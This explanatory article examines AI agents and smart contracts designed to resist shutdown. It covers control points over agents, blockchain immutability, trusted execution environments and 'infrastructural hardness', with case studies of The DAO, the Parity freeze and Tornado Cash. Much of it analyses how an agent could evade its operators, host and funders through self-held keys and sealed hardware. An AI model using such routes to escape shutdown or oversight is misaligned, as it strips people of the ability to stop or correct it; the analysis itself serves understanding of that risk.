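# AI agents and smart contracts built to be hard to stop: blockchain hosting, cryptocurrency funding and who can still intervene

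## How a program can be placed out of its author's reach

Some software runs where its author can no longer change it or switch it off. The best-known examples are smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain, which is a shared ledger that many independent computers keep and agree on by fixed rules. Since 2024, developers have tried to do the same with AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions such as posting messages, writing code or spending money. Some of these agents hold their own cryptocurrency, and some run in sealed hardware meant to shut out even the machine's owner.

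A running program relies on others besides its author, so whether such systems are unstoppable, as promoters and critics often call them, depends on those others too.

### Who can stop an ordinary agent

A developer might run an agent on a rented server. The agent calls a language model over the internet, posts from a social media account and pays for services with the developer's money. Five parties each hold a control point, meaning a part of the system through which they can stop the agent or change what it does.

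- The operator can end the process, rewrite the agent's instructions or revoke its passwords.
- The host, which owns the server, can shut down the machine or close the customer's account.
- The model provider can refuse the agent's requests or withdraw the model.
- The platforms where the agent has accounts can suspend them.
- Whoever holds the money, whether a bank, a payment company or the developer, can stop paying.

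*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that might sustain themselves, ranks this arrangement lowest of four levels of independence. A human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing power and means of payment, and "termination is trivial". At the second level, the agent earns enough to cover its own costs, but the host can still disable it by shutting down the machine.

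The model provider is easy to overlook because it plays no part in running the agent's server. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper about search systems that an organisation can run entirely by itself, lists changes in price, terms of service, permitted uses and access as risks of depending on an outside provider. An agent that sends every decision to such a provider runs the same risks. After a refusal, an operator can switch the agent to another model, perhaps one whose weights are free to download, but an agent without an operator can switch only if its software already allows it.

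Courts and regulators mostly act through these parties. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) uses the term "override power" for the ability to intervene decisively. Each of its examples involves an identifiable party who can comply: a cloud company that terminates a virtual machine, a platform that suspends an account, and a company that a regulator compels to change or close a service.

### Blockchains, private keys and contracts

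A blockchain does not depend on a single machine that someone could switch off. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from the academic Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), compare it to a public bulletin board where people can add messages (transactions) but not change or remove them. Computers called validators agree on the order of the transactions, earn fees for the work and, on many networks, lose a deposit if they cheat. When the system works, every reader sees the same finished record, and every valid transaction eventually gets into it, even if some validators want to keep it out.

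Each address on the ledger has a matching secret number, called a private key, and the network accepts a payment from that address only if it is signed with that key. A wallet is the software or hardware that stores the key. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, describes the key as a bearer asset, meaning that it works for whoever holds it, like a banknote. Nobody can revoke a private key the way a company can revoke a password to its own service, and normally nobody can reverse a payment that the network has made final.

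A smart contract uses the same ledger to store a program. On Ethereum, the best-known network for such programs, a contract has its own address and its own balance, and no user controls it unless the code gives a user some control. Ethereum's developer guide, in *Introduction to smart contracts*, has a toy example, a vending machine for cupcakes. Anyone may call its purchase function and pay one ether (Ethereum's currency) per cupcake. Only the address that deployed the contract may call its refill function. The contract works like this:

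1. The author signs a transaction that contains the code and pays a fee, known as gas. The network records the code at a new address, with a starting stock of 100 cupcakes.
2. Every computer that keeps the ledger now has a copy. The author's own computer plays no further part.
3. A customer signs a transaction that names the contract's address and the purchase function, and attaches the price and the gas.
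4. Every validator runs the function on the same inputs. The code checks the payment and the stock, moves a cupcake from the contract's balance to the customer's, and the network records the result.

Suppose the author now destroys the key and disappears. Steps 3 and 4 continue as before, because neither needs anything from the author. There is no hosting bill to pay, since each customer pays for the computation their purchase requires. Between calls the contract is only a record on the ledger, so there is no running process to kill. Without the key, nobody can refill the machine, so it sells its hundred cupcakes and then rejects every order. The code has no function for paying out the ether, so it stays in the contract permanently. The code also has no function for stopping sales, so the author could not have stopped them even with the key.

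The one remaining way to intervene is a hard fork, in which people who run the network adopt new rules that the old software rejects. If enough of them do so, they can change what the ledger records. Ethereum's community did this in 2016 after an attacker drained The DAO, an investment fund built as a smart contract.

### Admin keys and powers outside the contract

Many contracts have an admin key, a private key that lets its holder pause, upgrade or empty the contract. An immutable contract is one whose code nobody, including its author, can change or remove.

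A smart contract can be built so that it can be upgraded, even though nobody can alter the code at its address. *Upgrading smart contracts*, from the same developer guide, explains the usual method. Users call a contract known as a proxy, which keeps the balances and stores the address of a second contract containing the working code. The proxy runs each call with that second contract's code. Anyone with permission to change the stored address can therefore switch all later calls to new code without altering either contract's code, while users keep calling the same proxy and the money stays where it was.

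A contract can require several signatures for that change, for instance four out of seven, or a vote of token holders. It can also impose a timelock, a fixed delay between the decision and the change, which gives users time to withdraw their money but also holds up urgent repairs.

*Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (Qasse, Hamdaqa and Jónsson, 2024) examined over 44 million Ethereum contracts and found that about 3% were upgradeable. Only 0.34% of those had ever been upgraded. By this count nearly every contract is unchangeable, but an abandoned experiment counts as much as a contract that holds millions of dollars. The count also covers only upgrades, and a contract that can't be upgraded may still have an owner who can pause it or take its funds.

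Other powers lie outside the contract. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) sorts emergency powers by their reach (a whole network, one asset, one application, one feature of an application, or single accounts) and by who can trigger them (a fixed set of key holders, a delegated council, or a general vote). For example, Tether and Circle issue stablecoins, tokens meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar, and both companies can freeze their tokens at a chosen address. If they freeze a contract's tokens, the contract may keep running but be unable to move them. Whole networks can also intervene, as BNB Chain did when it halted in October 2022 after a $570 million exploit. On the Sui network, a freeze caught $162 million of the assets stolen from the Cetus exchange in 2025, and holders of 90.9% of the stake then voted to recover them.

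Elem and Talmon also cite a scan of 166 blockchain networks. It found that 16 had active functions for freezing funds and another 19 could add them with fairly small changes. How hard it is to stop a contract without an admin key therefore depends on its network and the tokens it holds.

### Why the language model stays off the blockchain

For practical purposes, no AI agent "on a blockchain" is a language model running in a smart contract. Blockchains are reliable because every validator repeats every computation. Allen and colleagues put the cost of computing this way at up to several orders of magnitude above that of ordinary cloud computing, which is tolerable for moving a balance but prohibitive for the billions of multiplications a model needs to produce each word. Language models are also too large, since a single Ethereum contract can hold only 24 kilobytes. A fairly small model of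 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, more than 600,000 times as much.

The validators must also reach exactly the same answer, and the hardware that runs language models may not produce one. Computers round the results of their sums, so the order of addition matters. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum is rounded down, but adding 0.4 to 0.4 first and then adding the 0.8 to 100 gives 101. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and combine them in different orders, so two machines can get slightly different numbers even when neither operator cheats, and sometimes the same machine does so on two runs. Some researchers have partly solved this by forcing a fixed order of addition, and others by accepting any result within a calculated margin. These methods leave the model on ordinary hardware and use the blockchain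 to settle disputes about its output.

Keeping secrets is another obstacle. The ledger is public by default, so anyone could read a private key stored in a plain contract.

A "blockchain-hosted" agent is usually a wallet and some contracts connected to a model that runs elsewhere. Algithami's review of 317 works finds several kinds of connection, ranging from agents that only read the ledger, to agents that draft transactions, to agents that sign transactions themselves. Contracts can also call a model through an oracle, a service that brings outside data or computation to the blockchain, and that model may belong to a commercial provider. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) recommends keeping shared records and payments on the ledger, and reasoning and execution off it. According to *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), the blockchain gives an agent payments, a lasting identifier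 and enforceable spending rules, but does nothing about errors in the model or poor governance.

So the host and the model provider are again points where someone can intervene. A contract may outlast its author by decades, but the agent that made it useful stops running when a server bill goes unpaid.

### Intelligence autonomy and execution autonomy

Companies that sell wallets and payment systems for agents often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, since it can then earn, spend and survive by itself. Allen and colleagues list this among the misconceptions of their field and trace it to two meanings of "autonomous". Intelligence autonomy, their term for the meaning used in AI research, is a system's ability to act on its own perception and learning instead of following fixed rules. Execution autonomy, the meaning blockchain developers use, is a contract's resistance to tampering,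 censorship and shutdown.

The cupcake machine has a lot of execution autonomy but no intelligence. The agent on the rented server may plan and act for days without help, but it has little execution autonomy because its host can shut it down almost instantly.

A wallet does not make the model reason better or stop the operator from turning off the server. On this account, the agent gains automation, because it can pay without a human approving each payment. Ordinary financial services can offer that too, through programming interfaces. Allen and colleagues do allow blockchain payments a narrower advantage, since the network treats an agent's payments like any others and they are hard to block through it.

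Qu and colleagues rate the wallet more highly. They call it a necessary component of a self-sustaining agent because the funds are controlled by a key rather than through an account in a verified human's name, and because nobody can disable a wallet at the level of the network's rules. The two positions differ less than they seem to, since a wallet can remove only one of the five control points, the party that holds the money. Even that control point remains on networks with freezing functions, and for balances in a stablecoin whose issuer can freeze them.

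Where the key is stored also matters, because the agent's software has to be able to use it, and on an ordinary server the operator and the host can inspect whatever the software can reach. Some builders therefore put the key in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a processor designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter its contents. A TEE can also give outsiders a signed statement of which code it is running, a process called remote attestation.

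### Infrastructural hardness

Hu and Rong treat how hard a decentralized agent is to stop as a matter of degree, rather than classing agents as either "stoppable" or "unstoppable". They divide the agent and the infrastructure beneath it into six layers. The first three, from the bottom up, are the cables and data centres, the protocols that route internet traffic, and the blockchain. The fourth is the decentralized compute network, a market in which many separate owners rent out computing power for cryptocurrency. The fifth is the TEE, and the sixth is the agent itself, with its model, memory and keys.

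Infrastructural hardness is their name for the degree to which all this resists intervention or collapse. They list six things that raise it:

- many machines in many places do the computing;
- the agent alone controls its keys and funds;
- changes to the rules need wide agreement;
- the agent can pay its way without relying on any one supplier;
- nobody can modify the code after release;
- earlier choices make later changes difficult.

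The list does not include the agent's intelligence. The same agent scores high if it keeps its keys in a TEE and conducts its affairs on a major blockchain, and low if it runs on a single company's cloud.

Hu and Rong define the hard end of the scale as a system that no single party can end. This is a weaker condition than the phrase "unstoppable AI" suggests, because many parties together might still end the system, as Ethereum's users did with The DAO. Hu and Rong sometimes write as if there were little difference between resisting one party and resisting many, for instance when they say that a validator cannot censor particular contracts without breaking the protocol's rules. The freezes that Elem and Talmon record show that some networks' rules provide for such censorship, and that participants in other networks have changed the rules under pressure.

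Hu and Rong note that an agent gains protection from each layer and remains vulnerable to failure at any of them. The vulnerability matters more. If an agent needs all its layers to work, a blockchain that is very hard to stop cannot make up for a host that is easy to shut down. Their scheme also places the model inside the agent's own protected environment. An agent that instead calls a commercial model over the internet has an extra dependency outside the six layers, and that dependency may well be the easiest to cut off.

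### Four separate questions

Hardness concerns whether anyone can stop or alter a system. People who call a system out of control often mean other things as well, so it helps to ask separately whether anyone can halt it, make it do something else while it keeps running, see what it does, and identify who made it.

| | Agent on a rented server | Contract with an admin key | Immutable contract with no admin key |
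|---|---|---|---|
| Halt it | Operator, host; often the model provider | Key holder, if the code allows a pause | No single party; the network acting together |
| Redirect it | Operator; in part the model provider | Key holder, if the code allows upgrades | No single party; the network acting together |
| See what it does | Operator and host; the model provider sees the requests | Anyone can read the ledger | Anyone can read the ledger |
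| Say who made it | Usually the host, from its customer records | The deploying address is public, the person behind it perhaps not | The deploying address is public, the person behind it perhaps not |

Whether anyone can inspect a program is a separate question from whether anyone can stop it. An immutable contract is among the most visible programs in existence, but being able to read it doesn't let anyone stop it. With sealed hardware, the owner can turn the machine off but is not supposed to be able to read what it is doing. Hu and Rong argue that such opacity makes the traditional means of holding someone to account "categorically inapplicable", since each supplier can reasonably disclaim what runs on the layer above. Their argument goes too far when applied to stopping a program, because an owner who cannot inspect it can still switch off the computer it runs on, even if a copy then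 starts on someone else's. The argument is more persuasive about inspection and responsibility, because a supplier who cannot tell what customers' programs do cannot refuse only the harmful ones.

Even if a court identifies and punishes the person who deployed a smart contract, that person may have no more power over it than anyone else.

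## The DAO (2016): a fund with no off switch that its network overrode

The DAO, short for "decentralized autonomous organization", was an investment fund whose smart contract had no admin key. In June 2016 an attacker used a flaw in its code to take about a third of its money. Five weeks later, a hard fork of Ethereum took the money back. In November 2017 an accident froze funds of similar dollar value in wallets made by Parity Technologies, and that time the network left the money frozen.

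### How the fund worked

Christoph Jentzsch of the German start-up Slock.it wrote most of the code, which the company published for anyone to reuse. For 28 days, ending on 28 May 2016, buyers sent ether to the contract and received tokens, at a basic rate of 100 tokens per ether. According to the DAO Wiki, kept by the fund's community, the contract then held 11.7 million ether, worth about $162 million. That was nearly 14% of all ether in existence.

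The fund needed people for anything outside the blockchain. A contractor who wanted money submitted a proposal, and volunteers called curators checked the contractor's identity before approving the address for payment. Token holders then voted, with votes weighted by the number of tokens each voter held. If the proposal passed, the contract paid the contractor, who was supposed to deliver something that earned a return for the fund.

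A holder who wanted to leave had to "split" from the fund. *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on The DAO* (2016), published on Hacking Distributed, a blog by academic cryptocurrency researchers, called this the only workable way to get ether out. A split created a second fund, a child DAO, with the departing holder as its only investor and curator. The holder could then propose a payment to themselves, vote for it and collect. The child ran the same code as its parent, so no money could leave it for about the first four weeks.

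The fund's website told buyers that its descriptions were only for education and that "The DAO's code controls" wherever they conflicted with the code. The DAO Wiki listed "immutable code-wise" among the fund's advantages. Slock.it could write a fix but could not install it without the token holders' approval.

These terms did not settle the fund's legal status, and neither of two later analyses gave anyone a way to stop the contract. Bitcoin Magazine's *A Legal Analysis of the DAO Exploit and Possible Investor Rights*, published soon after the attack, pointed out that Slock.it had denied in its own notes that using the software created a legally binding contract. Because nobody had incorporated the fund, the article said a court would probably treat it as an unincorporated association or a general partnership, in which each partner can be liable for all the debts. Anyone who sued the fund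 would still have had trouble finding a person who represented it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, instead examined the token sale and concluded that the tokens were securities. The SEC's (2017) announcement of its report warned that securities law can apply to such sales regardless of the terminology or technology used.

### The flaw

The attacker exploited the order of the steps in the split function. In simplified form, the function did the following:

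1. It calculated the caller's share of the fund, which was the caller's tokens, multiplied by the fund's ether and divided by the total number of tokens.
2. It moved that much ether into the child fund.
3. It paid the caller any reward due from the fund's earlier projects.
4. It set the caller's token balance to zero.

On Ethereum, a payment to a contract can run that contract's code. If an attacker split from the fund through their own contract, the payment at step 3 could run that contract's code while the fund still showed the attacker's full token balance. The code could then call the split function again.

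Suppose the fund holds 100 ether against 10,000 tokens, and the attacker has 1,000 tokens. The attacker's fair share is 1,000 × 100 / 10,000, or 10 ether. If the attacker's contract makes two more requests before the first one finishes, the figures change like this:

| | Attacker's recorded tokens | Ether in the fund | Ether in the child fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
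| First request reaches step 3 | 1,000 | 90 | 10 |
| Second request reaches step 3 | 1,000 | 80 | 20 |
| Third request reaches step 3 | 1,000 | 70 | 30 |
| All three requests finish | 0 | 70 | 30 |

The share stays at 10 ether each time because the function used totals that the fund had recorded for the whole split and a token balance that it had not yet updated (Daian, 2016, *Analysis of the DAO exploit*). If step 4 had come before step 3, the balance would have been zero at the second request.

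Ethereum limits how deeply calls can nest, which would have capped the gain at roughly 30 times the attacker's share. The attacker avoided the cap by transferring the tokens to another account just before step 4. The function then zeroed an already empty account, and the attacker moved the tokens back and started again.

The fund's creators already knew about this kind of bug. Daian notes that they had corrected the same programming pattern in a planned update, but only in a different function, so the split function would still have cleared the balance last. According to WithSecure Labs (2016), Stephan Tual, one of the creators, wrote on 12 June, five days before the attack began, that a bug of this kind in a similar project did not put The DAO at risk.

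### The locked ether and the failed freeze

On 17 June the attacker moved about 3.6 million ether into a child fund. Estimates of its value ranged from about $53 million to more than $60 million, the figure reported in *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million* (Morris, 2016). The estimates varied partly because the price of ether was falling. Finextra reported that it fell from $21 to $15 within hours and that exchanges had stopped withdrawals.

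The attacker now had to wait like any other departing holder. In a notice that day, *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2016) put the delay at about 27 days, so it would end around 14 July. The attacker would then need a further proposal to get the ether out of the child fund, and a split proposal needed at least a week of debate.

The rest of the money was still in the original contract and anyone could take it the same way. The fund had no pause function, so a group of volunteers used the exploit themselves. They drained what was left, originally worth around $100 million, into child funds of their own, intending to return it. They had no special authority over the contract, only the same access as the thief. Cryptonewz (2016) reported that someone had already obtained a stake in two of the new funds and could attack them in turn. Hacking Distributed had warned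 in May that splits were public and a stalker could join one.

Buterin's notice also proposed a soft fork, a tightening of the network's rules that older software still accepts. Miners, who did the work on Ethereum in 2016 that validators do today, would reject any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its children. The fork would not change any past transaction, and a majority of miners could impose the freeze on the rest.

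The non-profit Ethereum Foundation developed Geth, one of the main programs for running the network, and released a version that let miners vote on the freeze. *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) explained that they would vote through the gas limit, which caps the computation in each block. Miners can move this limit up or down a little at a time. Supporters of the freeze would lower it, and opponents would try to keep it at about 4.7 million. If it stood at 4 million or less at block 1,800,000, due around 30 June, the freeze would begin. A few approved accounts could then take out the frozen ether and return it to its owners. The freeze would also have applied to holders who had split honestly, but a later update exempted them.

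Two days before that deadline, Hacking Distributed (2016) described a flaw in the plan. Ethereum normally charges for failed transactions as well as successful ones, so flooding miners with work is expensive. Under the freeze, miners could not include any transaction that touched The DAO, so they could not collect its fee. An attacker could send transactions that ran a million demanding calculations and touched The DAO only at the very end. Miners would do all the calculations, throw the result away and earn nothing. The attacker could also offer an enormous fee to reach the front of the queue, because no miner could collect it.

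Screening the transactions beforehand would not have worked reliably. A sender could disguise The DAO's address or write code that called it only after a certain block. In general, the only way to find out what an arbitrary program will do is to run it, and that was the work miners needed to avoid. Writing for the Foundation in *Security Alert*, Lange (2016) rated both the likelihood and the severity of the problem as high and suggested voting against the freeze until someone found a better solution. There was time to find one because the stolen ether was still locked. The freeze never took effect.

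### What the hard fork changed

The remaining proposal was a hard fork. *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016) set out its terms for Geth. The developers listed The DAO, its child DAOs and their side accounts. At block 1,920,000, software that followed the fork would transfer all the ether in those accounts to a new contract, whose only function was to pay token holders one ether for every 100 tokens they handed in. The fund's curator would distribute some sums that did not fit this formula.

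The network reached that block on 20 July. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016), written later that day, describes the transfer as an "irregular state change" of about 12 million ether, covering both the attacker's share and the volunteers'. By then, the new contract had paid out about 4.5 million ether.

The fork did not erase any transactions, although people often call it a rollback. The attacker's withdrawals are still in the ledger, and so is The DAO's code. The new software moved the ether without running that code or requiring a signature. Immutability protects a contract's code, but the people who run the network can still agree to change the contract's balance.

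Nobody could order the keepers to do so. Wilcke wrote that neither the Foundation nor any other single body could make the decision, and that the Foundation would use a public vote to choose Geth's default setting. The vote ran on carbonvote, a website that weighted each vote by the ether in the voter's account. On the day of the fork, Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reported 87% in favour.

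That figure is a share of the votes cast and does not measure how much of the world's ether was used to vote. Voters also had little notice, and a holder who did not follow the dispute closely could easily have missed the vote. Wilcke announced its purpose on 15 July, with the count set for block 1,894,000. At the network's pace of about 6,000 blocks a day, that block fell on about 16 July.

Buterin's figure of roughly 85% of miners on the new chain measures the computing power behind the fork after it had happened. It is better evidence that the fork worked than that people wanted it. Miners had a financial reason to follow the majority, since coins mined on a chain that exchanges and users abandon may be worth very little. The default also mattered, because anyone who installed the new version of Geth joined the fork unless they started the program with an extra option to oppose it.

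Some users opposed the override and kept using the old ledger, which became Ethereum Classic. Their manifesto, the Ethereum Classic Declaration of Independence, promised a blockchain "free from censorship, fraud or third party interference". The transfer to the refund contract never happened on that chain, so the attacker's ether stayed in the child fund under the original rules.

Everyone who had owned ether before the split now owned the same amount on both chains. A payment signed for one chain was also valid on the other, so anyone could copy it across. *Onward from the Hard Fork* (Buterin, 2016) advised people who wanted to use their coins on the old chain to separate the two holdings first. It also announced that the Foundation would put its resources into the forked chain, which kept the name Ethereum.

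### Arguments over the fork

The case against the fork started from the fund's own terms. If the code was the whole agreement, then a person who used one of its functions had kept the agreement, even if the result surprised the people who wrote the code. Someone claiming to be the attacker argued this in an open letter and threatened legal action against any fork. CryptoCoinsNews reported that Buterin publicly doubted the letter's signature, but the argument does not depend on who wrote it. Andrew Vegetabile of the Litecoin Association, which promotes another cryptocurrency, also thought the attacker had acted within his legal rights.

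*An open letter to the attacker*, which a user posted on Reddit, used the same reasoning in reply. It pointed out that Ethereum's code also lets each miner decide which transactions to include. The attacker had accepted that rule by using the network, and so could not complain if miners refused to process the withdrawal. This is a good defence of the soft fork, under which miners would have refused it, but a weaker one of the hard fork, which moved ether in a way the existing rules did not allow.

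Another reply is that the terms were less clear than this argument requires. Buyers could read on the website that the code took precedence, and in the software notes that there was no binding contract. Bitcoin Magazine's article found it uncertain whether a court would enforce any of these terms. A court might have sided with the attacker, but the terms alone didn't make that certain.

Opponents also worried about what the fork would mean for later contracts. Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) warned that a rollback would "send a terrible message", because it was hard to see how smart contracts improved on paper ones if people could reverse them. The objection is reasonable, although courts can set aside paper contracts too. They do so under published rules, with judges who are supposed to have no stake in the outcome. Ethereum had no such procedure, so its users made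 one up in five weeks, and people who had lost money in the fund could vote.

The main argument for the hard fork was the loss investors faced. Hacking Distributed estimated that without any fork, they would lose between 30% and 100% of their money, depending on whether the volunteers could keep what they had saved. A successful freeze would have returned about 0.70 ether for each ether invested and locked up the attacker's part permanently. Only the hard fork could return everything. The same article declined to discuss the ideology but judged the hard fork technically the "cleanest, simplest, and most secure option".

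People also disagreed about who should lead the effort. Vegetabile complained that no cryptocurrency developer had ever been so involved in rescuing somebody else's application. Buterin said in an interview carried by The Verge Today that he was willing to go along with whatever most of the community wanted. That probably understates his influence and the Foundation's. They could not force miners to run their software, but they proposed the options, wrote much of the code, chose the default and decided which chain to support afterwards.

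### The Parity wallets

Parity Technologies, founded by Gavin Wood, wrote software for running Ethereum that had supported the 2016 fork. It also offered a multi-signature wallet, a contract that releases money only when several owners approve. Each wallet kept its own balance but, to save space, relied on one shared contract, called a library, for most of its code.

In July 2017, thieves took control of other people's wallets and stole about 150,000 ether, worth some $30 million. The Register's *$30 million below Parity* (2017) reported that volunteers had emptied other vulnerable wallets, holding 377,000 ether, before thieves could reach them. The volunteers rescued the money by using the same flaw as the thieves, as rescuers had done with The DAO.

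Parity published a corrected library on 20 July. The library contained a function for naming its owner, which Parity never called, and another that let the owner destroy it. According to the law firm Proskauer, a user named devops199 called the first function in November, became the owner, and then called the second. Every wallet that depended on the library lost the code it needed to send money. "I accidentally killed it," the user wrote, according to Finance Magnates. The user gained no access to the ether.

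By Parity's count, the accident froze 513,774 ether, worth $162 million, in 587 wallets. According to Cryptonewz (2017), $98 million of this belonged to Polkadot, another of Wood's projects. IBTimes UK's *Ethereum wallet firm was warned about critical bug* reported that Parity had first heard about the danger three months before the accident.

The library had effectively always had an off switch, available to whoever claimed the library first. Once someone used the switch, the library was gone. Parity was a known company with every reason to repair the damage, but it could not point the wallets to a new library because they had no setting for doing so. Patrick McCorry, a cryptocurrency researcher at University College London, told Fortune (2017) that only a hard fork could reactivate the contract. Volunteers could not help either, because the wallets no longer had a working function for sending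 ether.

Parity said it would "follow the will of the community" about releasing the money. Developers proposed several changes to Ethereum's rules that would have restored access, including EIP-156 and EIP-999. Users did not agree to adopt any of them, and no rescue fork followed.

### Why there was no second rescue

The owners of the wallets frozen in 2017 could not find enough people willing to run the software change that would have released their money. The change was technically possible. Ethereum's developers had already shown that new software could move ether out of a contract even when the contract's code did not allow it, and restoring a single library would have been a similar change. The ethical case was arguably easier than it had been for The DAO, because neither a thief nor anyone else had a rival claim to the frozen money.

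One likely reason is that far fewer people were affected. Thousands of people had bought The DAO's tokens, and many were among Ethereum's most committed users. The 2017 freeze affected a few hundred wallets, and one project owned most of the money in them. A fork would have meant asking everyone on the network to accept new rules mainly for the benefit of that project, whose founder also ran the company that had made the mistake. The Parity wallets also held less than a twentieth of the ether that The DAO had raised, although the two sums were almost equal in dollars because ether had become much more expensive.

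The lack of a deadline in the Parity case probably mattered too. In 2016, the attacker could have started withdrawing the ether in late July, after which no simple transfer between known accounts would have recovered it. People who were unsure had to decide before then, because doing nothing would have let the attacker take it. The Parity ether would stay where it was, so anyone with doubts could make the owners wait another month without losing anything themselves.

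The first fork had also made a second one harder to argue for. In June 2016, supporters could present a fork as an emergency measure for a young network, and nobody knew what the consequences would be. By late 2017, people knew that a fork could split the ledger, its users and its currency in two. A second rescue would also have made it harder to call the first an exception, and it would have given the next people to lose money through a faulty contract two precedents to cite.

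## Tornado Cash (from 2019): authors prosecuted while the contracts ran on

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from by pooling many people's deposits. Its developers, including Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov, put it on Ethereum in 2019 and gave up their power to change its central contracts the next year. The United States sanctioned it from August 2022 to March 2025, but the central contracts kept running throughout. A Dutch court sent Pertsev to prison for money laundering, and an American jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business.

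### How the pools hide a payment

Payments on Ethereum are public, so anyone who connects an address to a person can read that person's other payments from it too. Tornado Cash breaks the connection with pools that each accept deposits of one fixed size. In the pool for 100 ether, a payment works like this:

1. The depositor's software makes up a secret number. It sends 100 ether to the pool's contract along with a code computed from the secret, which does not give the secret away.
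2. The ether sits in the pool with other people's deposits of the same size.
3. Later, the depositor asks the contract to pay 100 ether to a fresh address. The request carries a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that the depositor knows the secret behind one of the deposits without showing which one.
4. The contract checks the proof, checks that nobody has already withdrawn that deposit, and pays.

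Willett (2024) explains in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the appeal ruling on the sanctions, that the protection depends on how many people use the pool. If only one person uses it, an observer can match the single deposit to the single withdrawal. With five users, each withdrawal has five possible sources, and with thousands the trail is very hard to follow.

A fresh address has no ether to pay the network's fee, and sending it some would create the link that the user wants to avoid. A third party called a relayer can instead submit the withdrawal, pay the fee, and deduct its costs and a charge from the amount withdrawn. In Willett's simplified example, the network fee is 1 ether and the relayer charges 2, so 97 of the 100 ether arrive. The relayer never holds the user's money, because the contract sends it straight to the address the user chose.

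### What the developers gave up and what stayed changeable

At first the developers could update the pool contracts. In 2020 they announced a "trusted setup ceremony", in which more than 1,100 people took part, and at least twenty contracts, including the pools, became permanently unchangeable.

The crowd was there to make withdrawals harder to forge. The proofs in step 3 rely on public numbers generated from secret ones, and anyone who knew all the secrets could forge withdrawals. Each participant added a secret and was supposed to destroy it, so a forger would have needed every participant's secret. Giving up an admin key doesn't take a crowd, because a developer can do it in one transaction without witnesses.

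The developers then announced a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) and a token, TORN, whose holders could vote on some matters if they locked their tokens in a governance contract. Most holders never did. The votes could start new projects and change optional features, but could not touch the pools. Willett's account of the parts, with the website added, comes to this:

| Part | What it did | Who could change it |
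|---|---|---|
| Pool contracts | Held deposits and paid withdrawals | Nobody after 2020 |
| Relayers | Submitted withdrawals and paid network fees | Each relayer, for its own service |
| Relayer registry | Listed relayers who had put up TORN and collected a fee from them | Changeable; not fixed like the pools |
| Governance contract | Held locked TORN, counted votes and received the registry's fees | Changeable; not fixed like the pools |
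| Website | Let people use the pools without writing their own software | Whoever hosted it |

A user could manage without any of the last four. But most people are unlikely to write their own software to make a payment, so the website was important in practice even though it was not part of the contracts.

### The sanctions and their effects

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that runs sanctions, listed Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022. In *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), the Treasury said that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. The thefts named in the announcement account for about $559 million of that, of which $455 million came from a single robbery by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking team. The Treasury also accused Tornado Cash of having "repeatedly failed to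 impose effective controls" against laundering, but nobody had been able to add controls to the pools since 2020.

The order forbade Americans to deal with Tornado Cash or its property. OFAC's list covered the website, a donation address and 37 smart contracts, including at least twenty that nobody could change. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *Treasury Sanctions Tornado Cash and Turns Up Heat on Mixers* (2022), OFAC had never before sanctioned a software protocol that was not an organisation. That November, OFAC replaced the listing with one that described an organisation, supposedly run by the DAO. The change mattered because sanctions law applies to persons and their property, and it was not obvious that a set of contracts was either.

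Companies that dealt with the project complied within days. GitHub, where the developers kept their source code, removed it and suspended several contributors' accounts. The project's website went offline. Circle froze its stablecoin at the listed addresses, and Infura and Alchemy, which carry requests from many wallets to Ethereum, stopped carrying those meant for the contracts. In September the Treasury said that people could still work with the code as long as they did not use it to move money, and GitHub put the code back. Americans with money in the pools could ask OFAC for a licence to withdraw it.

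None of this changed the pools. Orrick's *5 Things to Know About OFAC Sanctioning Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) pointed out in August that the code could run without maintenance from its developers. Anyone with their own connection to Ethereum, from privacy enthusiasts to the Lazarus Group, could still deposit and withdraw.

*Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a 2024 study by Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found an immediate and lasting fall in transactions and in the variety of users. Yet for most pools, net flows (deposits minus withdrawals) later recovered and passed their earlier level. Net flows can rise even as transactions fall. A pool with 100 deposits and 95 withdrawals in a month grows by 5 deposits, while one with 20 deposits and 10 withdrawals grows by 10.

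The fall in users matters because Tornado Cash protects each user by hiding them among the others. The sanctions could not stop the contracts, but they could scare away law-abiding users and so make the remaining ones easier to trace. How far this happened is less clear. The Defiant's *NY Fed Report Shows Mixed Impact of Tornado Cash Sanctions* reported that substantial pools remained, and Ledger Insights' *NY Fed paper* noted that the mixer was still working two years after the sanctions.

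Ethereum's own operators could also intervene. Builders assemble transactions into blocks, validators called proposers add the blocks to the ledger, and either can leave a transaction out. According to The Defiant, most builders complied with the sanctions, while some kept processing Tornado Cash transactions on principle.

A contract stays usable even if only a few block producers accept its transactions. If the producers of four out of five blocks refuse them, a withdrawal has a one-in-five chance of entering each new block. It then waits five blocks on average, or about a minute, because Ethereum adds a block every twelve seconds. To shut the contracts out completely, nearly all producers would have to refuse, or a majority of validators would have to reject any block that contained such a transaction. Brownworth and colleagues called the evidence on cooperation mixed, and Ledger Insights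 reported their conclusion that Ethereum's resistance to censorship is "tenuous". The contracts stayed usable partly because nobody organised a wider refusal, and nobody could be sure that this would last.

### Can anyone own a contract that nobody controls?

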